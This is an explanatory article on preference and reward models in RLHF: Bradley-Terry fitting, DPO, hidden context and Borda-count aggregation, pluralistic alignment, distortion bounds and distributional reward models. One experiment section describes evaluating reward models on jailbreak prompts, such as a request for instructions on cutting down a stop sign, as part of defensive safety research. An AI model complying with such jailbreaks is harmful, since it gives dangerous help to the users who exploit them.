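# Personalized, distributional and hidden-context preference models

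## How a reward model is trained from many people's choices

A preference model predicts which of two answers a person would rather have. Developers of language models rely most on one kind, the reward model, which learns from people's choices and scores any answer by how much people would prefer it. Developers then train the language model (called the policy) to write answers that score well. Most reward models learn from everyone's choices together, with no record of who made them. Such a pooled reward model works well where people agree, but it gives each answer a single score even where they disagree.

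Distributional reward models predict a spread of scores for an answer. Hidden-context models account for influences on a choice that are missing from the data, such as who made it. Personalized models predict one user's choices. All three modify reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training procedure.

### From a choice to a trained policy

A language model that has only learned to continue internet text makes a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only this training, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with unrelated text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and related training, named Bush, gave the dates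 of his two terms and stopped.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that later work has followed. To build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to supply the human judgment. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts.

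Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and the team fitted a reward model to all the pairs. The reward model was a language model whose last layer was replaced with one that outputs a single number. In the final step, the policy generated answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

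Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with RLHF, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Language models now often judge answers in place of people. Lambert reports that academic studies find these synthetic comparisons about as useful as human ones, though the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

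### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to scores, a developer needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score $r$ and makes the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

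The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that a person prefers A. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both doesn't change the probability.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For one comparison, with $r_c$ the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ that of the rejected one, the quantity to minimise is the log-loss:

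$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

Suppose the model scores A one point above B. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them. Over many judgments of the same pair, the pushes balance out. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that minimising the loss moves the model's predicted win rates towards the win rates in the data. If 73% of judgments favour A, A's score should settle one point above B's.

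*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that a labeler may reward confidence even in a wrong answer, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. The Bradley-Terry model treats all disagreement as chance variation around a single pair of scores. It interprets a 73–27 split as if every judge had the same 73% chance of choosing the more popular answer.

### Staying close to the starting point

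A reward model is only a stand-in for people, and it is reliable only on text resembling what it learned from. A policy that chases its score without restraint can drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as, and they measure the distance by KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). In words: take the answers that the policy writes, work out for each the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy is to write it than the starting model was, and average. In symbols, with $\pi$ for the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the answer:

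$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If the starting model writes short and long answers equally often, a policy that does the same has a KL divergence of zero, counting only length. A policy that writes short answers 90% of the time has a divergence of about 0.37. Training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, where a larger constant $\beta$ penalises moving away from the starting model more heavily.

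This trade-off has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in a form equivalent to

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\propto$ means "is proportional to": for each prompt, a single scaling factor makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the starting model with its probabilities tilted towards high reward, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the tilt steeper.

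The same equation lets a developer train a policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the reward of an answer as $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so that term cancels, and the log-loss can train the policy directly. This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the policy currently has the pair in the wrong order. DPO is simpler than the full procedure and takes less compute, and Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 were both trained with it. But it rests on the same assumption about choices and learns from the same kind of data.

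### Where the record of who chose what disappears

Each entry in that data contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, but not the identity of the person who chose. Ouyang and colleagues knew which contractor had made which choice, because in one experiment they split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. But their loss function doesn't include the contractor's identity, so the reward model never receives it. Lambert notes that some early projects also discarded information about how strongly labelers preferred an answer, by reducing their marks on an eight-point scale to a win or loss for training.

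How much it matters that a reward model averages people's choices depends on why they disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time when comparing two responses. Some of the disagreement must come from slips and near-ties, which averaging rightly smooths out. Some may come from lasting differences in taste. Data that lists the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response without recording who made the choice can't be used to separate the two.

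Pooling choices from different people can hide what each of them prefers. Suppose half the users of a system like short answers, half like long ones, and each person picks the favoured length 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2 points in favour of that length. When the choices are pooled, short answers win exactly 50% of comparisons, so the reward model learns a difference of zero, which matches nobody's preference. By the formula for the best policy, equal rewards leave the balance between short and long answers as it was in the starting model, so the policy learns nothing about length from these choices. If each choice were labelled with the person who made it, the same data would show two clear and opposite preferences.

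An uneven split causes a different problem. If short answers win 60% of the pooled comparisons, the score difference is only 0.41. But if the starting model writes both lengths equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy writes short answers 98% of the time, so the 40% of choices that favored long answers have almost no effect on what users see. Real training only approximates this optimum. Length preference here is an example of hidden context. When hidden context is present, a pooled reward model tends to rank answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the others.

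Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, describe the target of current practice as an average of what each user would prefer. They object that preferences from different value systems may not be comparable, and that a central target risks imposing the values of a model's makers on everyone else.

There are fair reasons to pool people's preferences. A system sometimes has to settle on one action, and then those preferences have to be combined somehow. Pooled training can also carry over to people outside the training group. In the five-group experiment, the reward models predicted the choices of unfamiliar contractors 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the contractors they had learned from, and a separate set of new contractors liked InstructGPT about as much as the originals did. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the new contractors came from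 the same vendors. Ouyang and colleagues themselves described their model as aligned to "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers.

### What to aim for instead

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that RLHF treats human variation as noise when it is signal. They define three ways for a model to respect that variation instead of targeting one average preference. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate all three in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets.

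**Overton pluralism** means showing the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. On car-free streets, the model would present the case for expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and leaving access as it is. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Someone has to decide which answers meet that standard, and deciding badly means presenting fringe positions as equal to well-supported ones. Stating how much support each view has would help, though models were poor at this in 2024.

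**Steerable pluralism** means taking on a view on request. A model told to put access for people with limited mobility first should reason consistently from that priority. Somebody must also decide which perspectives to offer, and a broad label such as a nationality encourages stereotyping. Wu and Bodhwani add that a change in the answer proves little, because a model can respond strongly to a group's name and still misrepresent what its members think.

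**Distributional pluralism** means matching a population's proportions. If 50% of residents favour broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should give those answers at those rates when asked repeatedly. This suits a researcher piloting a survey, and standard alignment training seems to move models away from it. It has an obvious flaw as a rule for ordinary conversation. If half of all people believe a common misconception, nobody wants a model that asserts it half the time, a point Rafailov and colleagues had made in another context. The aim also requires a named population, which a general-purpose chatbot does not have.

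The aims can conflict, because a model that lists every reasonable position in each reply does not reproduce the rates at which people hold them.

A fourth aim is to serve the individual, though sources disagree on whether this is a separate category. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalization as steerable pluralism, since the model steers to one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani treat it separately, which is more useful because serving an individual requires different evidence from representing a population. To show that a system serves a particular woman in Leeds, a researcher has to predict her next choice. Doing so doesn't show that the system represents Leeds, and a system that matches the city's opinions to the percentage point could still be wrong about her.

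### Which methods serve which aim

A developer can put information about preferences into the prompt, into the parameters during training, or into a rule for combining several outputs. Each method can serve more than one purpose, though developers tend to use certain methods for certain purposes.

A common approach to the Overton aim is to gather several answers and merge them. Modular Pluralism, for example, gets answers from separate models for different communities and has another model summarise them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses RLHF to train one small model to cover the range of answers by itself. Wu and Bodhwani could match 29 papers to an aim and a human reference group, and only four of those pursue the Overton aim.

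To steer a model, researchers use instructions and profiles in the prompt, reward models that take a group as an input, and policies that let a user adjust the balance between objectives. To match a population, they mostly train on the full distribution of answers to survey questions instead of only the majority answer. Serving individuals requires reward models that infer a user's type or fit a short list of user weights, or a memory of past conversations that the policy can use.

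Despite their name, distributional reward models don't fit neatly into any of these pairings. They predict a distribution of scores for a single answer, so a developer can use them to see where people are likely to disagree. The developer still has to decide what the policy should do in those cases.

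## What a single reward model learns when people disagree

A pooled reward model gives each answer a single score, so it has to combine the preferences of people who disagree, and its developers usually don't decide how. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains why training ends up applying the Borda count.

### Hidden context, defined

Let $u(a, z)$ be the utility of answer $a$ when the hidden context is $z$. The reward model receives $a$ and the prompt but never $z$, which varies from one comparison to the next. In this framework, once $z$ is fixed, so is the choice: the answer with the higher utility wins, and a tie is a coin flip. All the apparent randomness in the data comes from $z$. The share of comparisons that $a$ wins against $b$ is therefore

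$$p(a,b) = P_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_z\big[u(a,z) = u(b,z)\big]$$

and these win rates are all that pooled training has to go on.

Siththaranjan and colleagues name four sources of hidden context. The most obvious is that people differ, in which case $z$ is the identity of the person choosing. Another is that a dataset can mix labeling objectives. One part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, records which answer people found more helpful, and another part records which they found less harmful. A developer who merges the two hides which question each labeler was answering. People may also have information that the model lacks, such as the date. Finally, judgment is noisy, and $z$ can stand for the random error in how a person values each answer.

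### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The Borda count of an answer is its average win rate against all $n$ candidates, with the answer's match against itself counting as a tie:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b), \qquad p(a,a) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Suppose a developer fits scores $r(a)$ by minimising the usual log-loss plus a small penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a r(a)^2$, that keeps the scores finite. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that $a$ then scores higher than $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count.

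The proof is short. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. For a single pair, the derivative of the log-loss is the predicted win rate minus the actual one. So, with constants absorbed into $\lambda$,

$$\lambda\, r(a) + \sum_{b}\big[\sigma(r(a) - r(b)) - p(a,b)\big] = 0$$

The term for $b = a$ is ½ − ½, so including it does no harm. Moving the win rates to the other side gives

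$$n \cdot BC(a) = \lambda\, r(a) + \sum_{b}\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$$

The function $f(t) = \lambda t + \sum_b \sigma(t - r(b))$ is the same for every answer and always rises with $t$. Since $n \cdot BC(a) = f(r(a))$, one answer has a higher Borda count than another exactly when it has a higher score.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the key mathematical identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

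The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs sampled uniformly from the candidates, and a model that can assign any score to each answer. The result still holds if the developer draws both answers in a pair independently from some other distribution, but the Borda average is then weighted by that distribution. No real reward model meets the assumption about scoring.

### Two worked examples

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 10, mentioning it has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, compared with 0 for leaving it out. But mentioning it wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 1.39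 points lower. The result would be the same if the students who need the grant gained 1,000 units instead of 10.

As with answer length, training the policy widens the gap. If $\beta$ is again 0.1 and the starting model mentions the grant in half its answers, the best policy mentions it in about one answer in a million.

The other example has three answers, A, B and C, and no extreme preferences. In it, 60% of people rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A.

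| Answer | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% (tie) | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| B | 40% | 50% (tie) | 100% | 0.63 |
| C | 40% | 0% | 50% (tie) | 0.30 |

B gets the top score, although 60% of people prefer A to B. Solving for the scores with no penalty term puts B about 0.31 points above A, so the model predicts that 42% of people would pick A over B. This happens because everyone ranks C below B, which raises B's score. If the developer drops C from the comparisons, A scores higher than B.

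The ranking therefore depends on which other answers are in the pool. Adding three rewordings of A that people can't tell apart from the original moves A ahead of B, with A winning 54% of its comparisons with other answers and B winning 52%. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular hazard for language models, which easily produce many paraphrases of one answer. One remedy they describe gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but someone then has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

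Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model can misrank answers even when majorities don't outvote people with more at stake. In one of their examples, the first answer has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, the second has a utility of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and the third has a utility of 2 for everyone. The expected utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair the majority picks the answer with the higher expected utility. The reward model still ranks the second answer first, because its Borda count is 0.60 and the first answer's is 0.57.

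Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems reduce the judgments on each pair to a majority verdict before training. This amounts to using the Copeland rule instead of the Borda count, ranking answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. It would put A first in the table above and discard the size of the minority on each pair.

### When the model cannot score each answer freely

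A real reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes every score from these lists with the same parameters. Changing one score therefore changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the trained model can rank one answer below another even though every labeler prefers it. Training has to find one set of weights for all the comparisons, so the model can reverse a unanimous preference if that pair has little influence on the overall fit.

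Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's shortfall into a part due to information that the representation discards and a part due to disagreement that no single set of scores could fit. Their example has three answers in a cycle, where two-thirds of choices favour the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Groups can produce such cycles even when each member is consistent. A model whose representation can't distinguish the first answer from the third wrongly predicts an even split between them. A finer representation lets the model tell all three apart, but to match the choices it would have to score each answer 0.69 points above the next, including the third above the first. Those gaps add up to 2.08, but the gaps between any three scores must sum to zero around the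 cycle.

As the representation gets finer, less information is lost but more of these cycles become visible. Dong and colleagues tested this on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot dialogues, and found that total error was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. More detail can't make the best possible fit worse, because the model could ignore it, so the extra error must come from how the scores were fitted or constrained. The cycles impose a firmer limit, which extra capacity can't remove from a model that outputs one score per answer.

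### What comparisons leave out

The learned order does match expected utility in one common case. Each answer's utility can be written as its average plus a deviation that depends on the hidden context. If the deviations are independent across answers and all follow the same distribution, such as a bell curve, the answer with the higher average also has the higher Borda count. Ordinary slips of judgment plausibly fit this description, so pooling probably handles them as its designers intended. The grant example doesn't fit, because the utility of leaving the grant out never deviates from its average, while the utility of mentioning it is 2.2 below its average for most users and 8.8 above it for the rest.

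Outside such cases, a better algorithm would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations choosing between answers $a$ and $b$, where $a$ is always worth zero. In the first population, $b$ is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, an average of +1. In the second, $b$ is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. Half of each population chooses $b$, so no method that receives only the choices can tell the populations apart, however many choices it has. Halpern and colleagues show that the problem remains when individuals choose probabilistically, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

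A developer who wants expected utility therefore needs another kind of data, such as several choices linked to the same person. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) propose recording how long each choice takes, on the grounds that people decide faster when they care more. In the first imaginary population, the people who choose $b$ would be quick and those who choose $a$ would be slow. In the second, the reverse would hold.

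Echenique and colleagues use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision-making in psychology. A person's evidence wanders randomly while drifting towards the better option at a speed $v$, equal to the difference in utility, and the person chooses when the evidence reaches a boundary at $+b$ or $-b$. The chance of choosing the first option is $\sigma(2bv)$, so the model reduces to Bradley-Terry if response times are ignored. They derive a weight for each response time, larger for quick choices, and average the weighted choices. They prove that this average converges to the true average difference in utility, even if every labeler is anonymous and makes only one choice.

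In simulations, the error of the ordinary method levelled off above zero, while the error of the method that uses response times kept shrinking. A second test used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The response-time method's estimate of the average preference had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the target (1 is a perfect match in direction), compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for the ordinary method, which is a small gain on a simple task. With chatbot answers, people would spend much of the recorded time reading, and the method also assumes that everyone is equally cautious. Still, standard preference datasets don't record response times, and doing so would take little effort.

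### Why labelers might misreport

Voting theorists have long known that people can gain by lying under the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward models have the same problem. In the three-answer example, B ranks above A even though A is the favourite of 60% of people. If more than a third of that 60% claim to prefer C to B, B wins fewer comparisons with C and A comes first.

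The other 40% can respond by also claiming to prefer C to B. C would then win, an outcome they prefer to A. The reward model would give its top score to C, even though everyone ranks C below B.

How much strategic misreporting matters depends on who supplies the labels. A contractor paid to compare answers has little reason to misreport and seldom knows what the other candidates are. Users who give feedback on a product they rely on have more at stake, as does an organised group that wants to shift a chatbot's politics. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems. Researchers who train neural networks to run auctions estimate the most a bidder could gain by misreporting, but An and Du warn that the search for the most profitable lie can miss it, which makes a system look safer than it is.

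### Is the Borda count a bad rule?

Siththaranjan and colleagues also interpret the Borda count as an average of percentiles. Each person's ranking places an answer at some percentile among all the candidates, and the count averages these percentiles across people. No one can move an answer further than from one end of their own list to the other, so the students who need the grant can't outweigh those who find it mildly annoying.

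The same limit also prevents a small group from getting its way just because its preferences are intense. Under expected utility, a group with intense enough preferences would get its way whatever those preferences were, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Expected utility also requires a common scale on which one person's 10 means the same as another's. If a developer asked people how strongly they felt, people would have an incentive to exaggerate.

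Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring breadth of support over depth. It tends to select compromises that no group strongly objects to, and critics reply that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones. The Borda count seems a reasonable way to settle questions of tone or format, where everybody has about the same at stake, but a poor way to decide whether to tell students about financial aid, where the stakes are unequal. A pooled reward model treats both kinds of question alike, and its scores don't show which kind a question is. This is part of the case for predicting a spread of scores instead.

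### How much welfare pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds how much average utility a training method can lose when people disagree. It assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, choosing $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(k(u(a) - u(b)))$, where $u$ is that person's utility. A larger $k$ means that choices track utility more reliably. The distortion of a training method is the best average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 means that the method achieves the best possible average utility for every population.

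If each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-k}}{1 - e^{-k}}$$

which is about 2.5 when $k$ is 5. To see where the loss comes from, suppose that 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. With $k = 5$, the enthusiasts pick the special answer 99% of the time and everyone else rejects it 62% of the time. Every pair of answers then splits almost exactly 50–50, so the data can't identify the special answer. Yet its average utility is 0.20, against 0.08 for each of the others.

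Standard RLHF does worse than this minimum. Without a KL limit on how far the policy may move from the starting model, its worst-case distortion is at least about $k$ for large $k$, and at most about $k^2/4$. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in $k$.

The construction behind the exponential result has three answers. Most people value $c$ highly, $a$ slightly and $b$ not at all, while a tiny minority values $b$ highly. Nearly all the comparisons involve $c$, which usually beats both $a$ and $b$, but $b$ loses slightly less often because of the minority. The reward model therefore scores $b$ above $a$. The starting model almost never writes $c$, and the KL limit prevents the policy from learning to, so the choice is effectively between $a$ and $b$, and the policy ends up writing $b$.

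Gölz and colleagues constructed this worst case. It depends on people comparing answers very different from those the starting model tends to write. Whether anything so bad can happen when the compared answers match the model's own is an open question. But developers often reuse old preference data on new models, so a mismatch is not unusual. The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. In principle, the top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average user than one ranked lower.

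An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the minimum distortion, with or without a KL limit. Instead of scoring answers, it trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons against any other permitted policy. In the three-answer example, with no KL limit, it would choose A. But it still draws everyone's answers from the same mix, and its guarantee covers only the population as a whole.

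Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group on a list fixed in advance, even when the groups overlap, by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and using held-out ratings to measure how satisfied people would be. For the worst-served group, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. A distortion of 1.28 means that the best single mix of coffees for that group would have given its members 28% more utility than they got. Nash learning's distortion was far below the exponential bound, and letting the policy use group membership removed most of the loss.

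## Reward models that predict a spread of scores

A pooled reward model can give the same score to an answer that everyone finds passable and to one that half of people love and half dislike. A distributional reward model separates the two cases by predicting how likely each possible score is for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who linked pooled training to the Borda count, also proposed distributional preference learning, a way to learn these distributions from ordinary comparisons.

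### Two ways to represent the spread

The method keeps the data and changes the reward model's last layer and its loss. In the mean-and-variance form, the last layer outputs two numbers for each answer, the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of a bell curve of scores. The predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is the chance that a score drawn from A's curve is higher than one drawn from B's. If the person chose A, the loss is

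$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. When people split over a pair, a pooled reward model can only move the two scores closer together. This model can also widen the curves.

In the categorical form, the last layer outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced score levels. The predicted chance that A wins adds up every combination in which A's level is higher than B's, and ties count half:

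$$-\log \sum_i \sum_j p_A(i)\, p_B(j)\, w_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = 1 \text{ if } i > j,\ \tfrac{1}{2} \text{ if } i = j,\ 0 \text{ if } i < j$$

Suppose scores can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Answer A divides people, so the model gives it a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0. Answer B is bland, with an 80% chance of scoring 0.5 and a 10% chance of each extreme. A wins outright when it scores 1 and B doesn't, which has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. They tie with probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.10, and a tie counts as half a win. The predicted chance that A wins is 0.54 + 0.05 = 59%, so the loss is 0.53 if the person chose A and 0.89 if they chose B.

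Bell curves with the same means (0.6 and 0.5) and standard deviations (0.49 and 0.22) give nearly the same prediction, 57%. But A's curve peaks at 0.6, a score nobody in this example would give A.

Both losses treat the two scores as independent draws, as if different people had judged A and B. But the same person judges both, and someone who dislikes long answers will mark both down if both are long.

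### Disagreement and lack of data

A reward model's score can be uncertain because there is too little data or because people's ratings vary. Statisticians call the second kind aleatoric uncertainty. If a thousand people have rated an answer and only half of them love it, more ratings won't narrow the spread. Distributional preference learning aims to capture this kind of uncertainty, so it would still predict a range even with unlimited data.

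Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, so more data reduces it. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), for example, ten reward models trained separately on the same data with the same settings gave different scores to the same answer. Those differences don't show that people disagree about the answer. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for estimating this kind of uncertainty. The most common method is to train several reward models, or several last layers on top of one shared model, and take the standard deviation of their scores. In its experiments, the size and starting point of the underlying model affected the quality of the estimates most.

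A developer who mistakes disagreement between people for a lack of data will waste money on labels, because a contested answer stays contested however many labels it gets. The developer should instead collect more labels for answers on which the separately trained models differ. Distributional preference learning has no separate output for lack of data, so its predicted spread on unfamiliar text is a guess.

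### How much the visible text accounts for

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset with a version of $r^2$, a standard measure in regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\text{Var}[\hat\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2(a)]}$$

The numerator is the variance of the mean scores across answers. The extra term in the denominator is the average variance within a single answer's predicted spread. If these are 3 and 1, $r^2$ is 0.75, so the text of the prompt and answer accounts for three-quarters of the variation in scores, and hidden context accounts for the rest. Unlike $r^2$ in ordinary regression, which compares predictions with observed values, this measure is calculated entirely from the model's own predictions, so it is accurate only if the predicted spreads are accurate.

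### The 2023 experiment

The first test used HH-RLHF, a dataset that mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. A model could work out from the prompt which objective the labeler had used, because most prompts in the helpfulness part were ordinary requests, while most in the harmlessness part were written to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the objective better, the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite objective.

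They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B as a reward model. In the mean-and-variance form, $r^2$ was 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the two combined. In the categorical form, it was 0.63 on helpfulness, 0.53 on harmlessness and 0.41 on the two combined. Both forms thus detected the mixing, though neither was given information about it. But $r^2$ for the same helpfulness data was 0.89 in one form and 0.63 in the other, so it is useful for comparing datasets under one method and means little as an absolute number.

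The team also tested whether the spread could make a reward model safer. They took 187 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and paired a safe answer with a harmful one for each. One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. An answer that complies is both helpful and harmful, so a model trained on labels for helpfulness and harmlessness should give it a wide spread. The team penalised wide spreads by scoring each answer at a low quantile, the score it had only a 1% chance of falling below.

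| Reward model | Labels | Harmful answer scored above safe one | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Pooled | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Pooled | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, using the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, using the 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
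| Categorical, using the 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The categorical model scored by the low quantile made the wrong choice on 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the pooled model, but lost 2 points of helpfulness accuracy. The whole gain came from scoring by the low quantile, since both distributional models did worse than the pooled one when the team used the mean.

This is a good demonstration, but on a problem built to suit the method. A language model supplied half the labels, the hidden context was a labeling instruction rather than a difference between people, and nobody trained a policy on the resulting scores.

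### A test on real disagreement

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reexamined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of chatbot answers. MultiPref has four judgments per pair and HelpSteer2 has three to five. People clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers sorted samples of these pairs by the cause of disagreement, often finding more than one. Length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and errors in an answer did so in 14% and 24%. Most of this disagreement therefore seems to come from taste or ambiguous requests, though some comes from people missing mistakes.

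The test was whether a reward model could identify the contested pairs. It was scored by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Pooled reward models, which are trained on every label, scored between 0.40 and 0.49 when the size of the score gap was used to rank pairs. This was no better than guessing, although in theory the gap should be small where people disagree.

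Mean-and-variance models trained with the 2023 loss reached an AUROC of 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2, but they correctly predicted only 53% and 57% of individual choices, compared with 64% to 68% for pooled models. Zhang and colleagues changed the training to use the strength of each preference, including ties, and to allow the two answers' scores to be correlated, with more correlation where more people had called a tie. Accuracy then recovered fully, and AUROC rose to 0.615 and 0.582. A third model, which learned the distribution of people's 1-to-5 ratings on HelpSteer2, reached 0.648.

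That is still a weak detector, but it can be useful for sorting prompts. The researchers ran the ratings model on WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to real users' prompts, and read the 50 prompts it marked as most divisive. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge favoured the complying answer every time.

### Quantiles and diffusion

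A bell curve has one peak, so it poorly represents two opposed groups of raters. The model in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) instead predicts 19 quantiles of the score, from the 5% point to the 95% point. Each quantile has its own asymmetric loss. For the 90% quantile, the loss for predicting too low is nine times the loss for predicting too high by the same amount, so training moves the prediction to the point where about 10% of ratings are higher. The model does this for 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and a second network weights the attributes based on the prompt.

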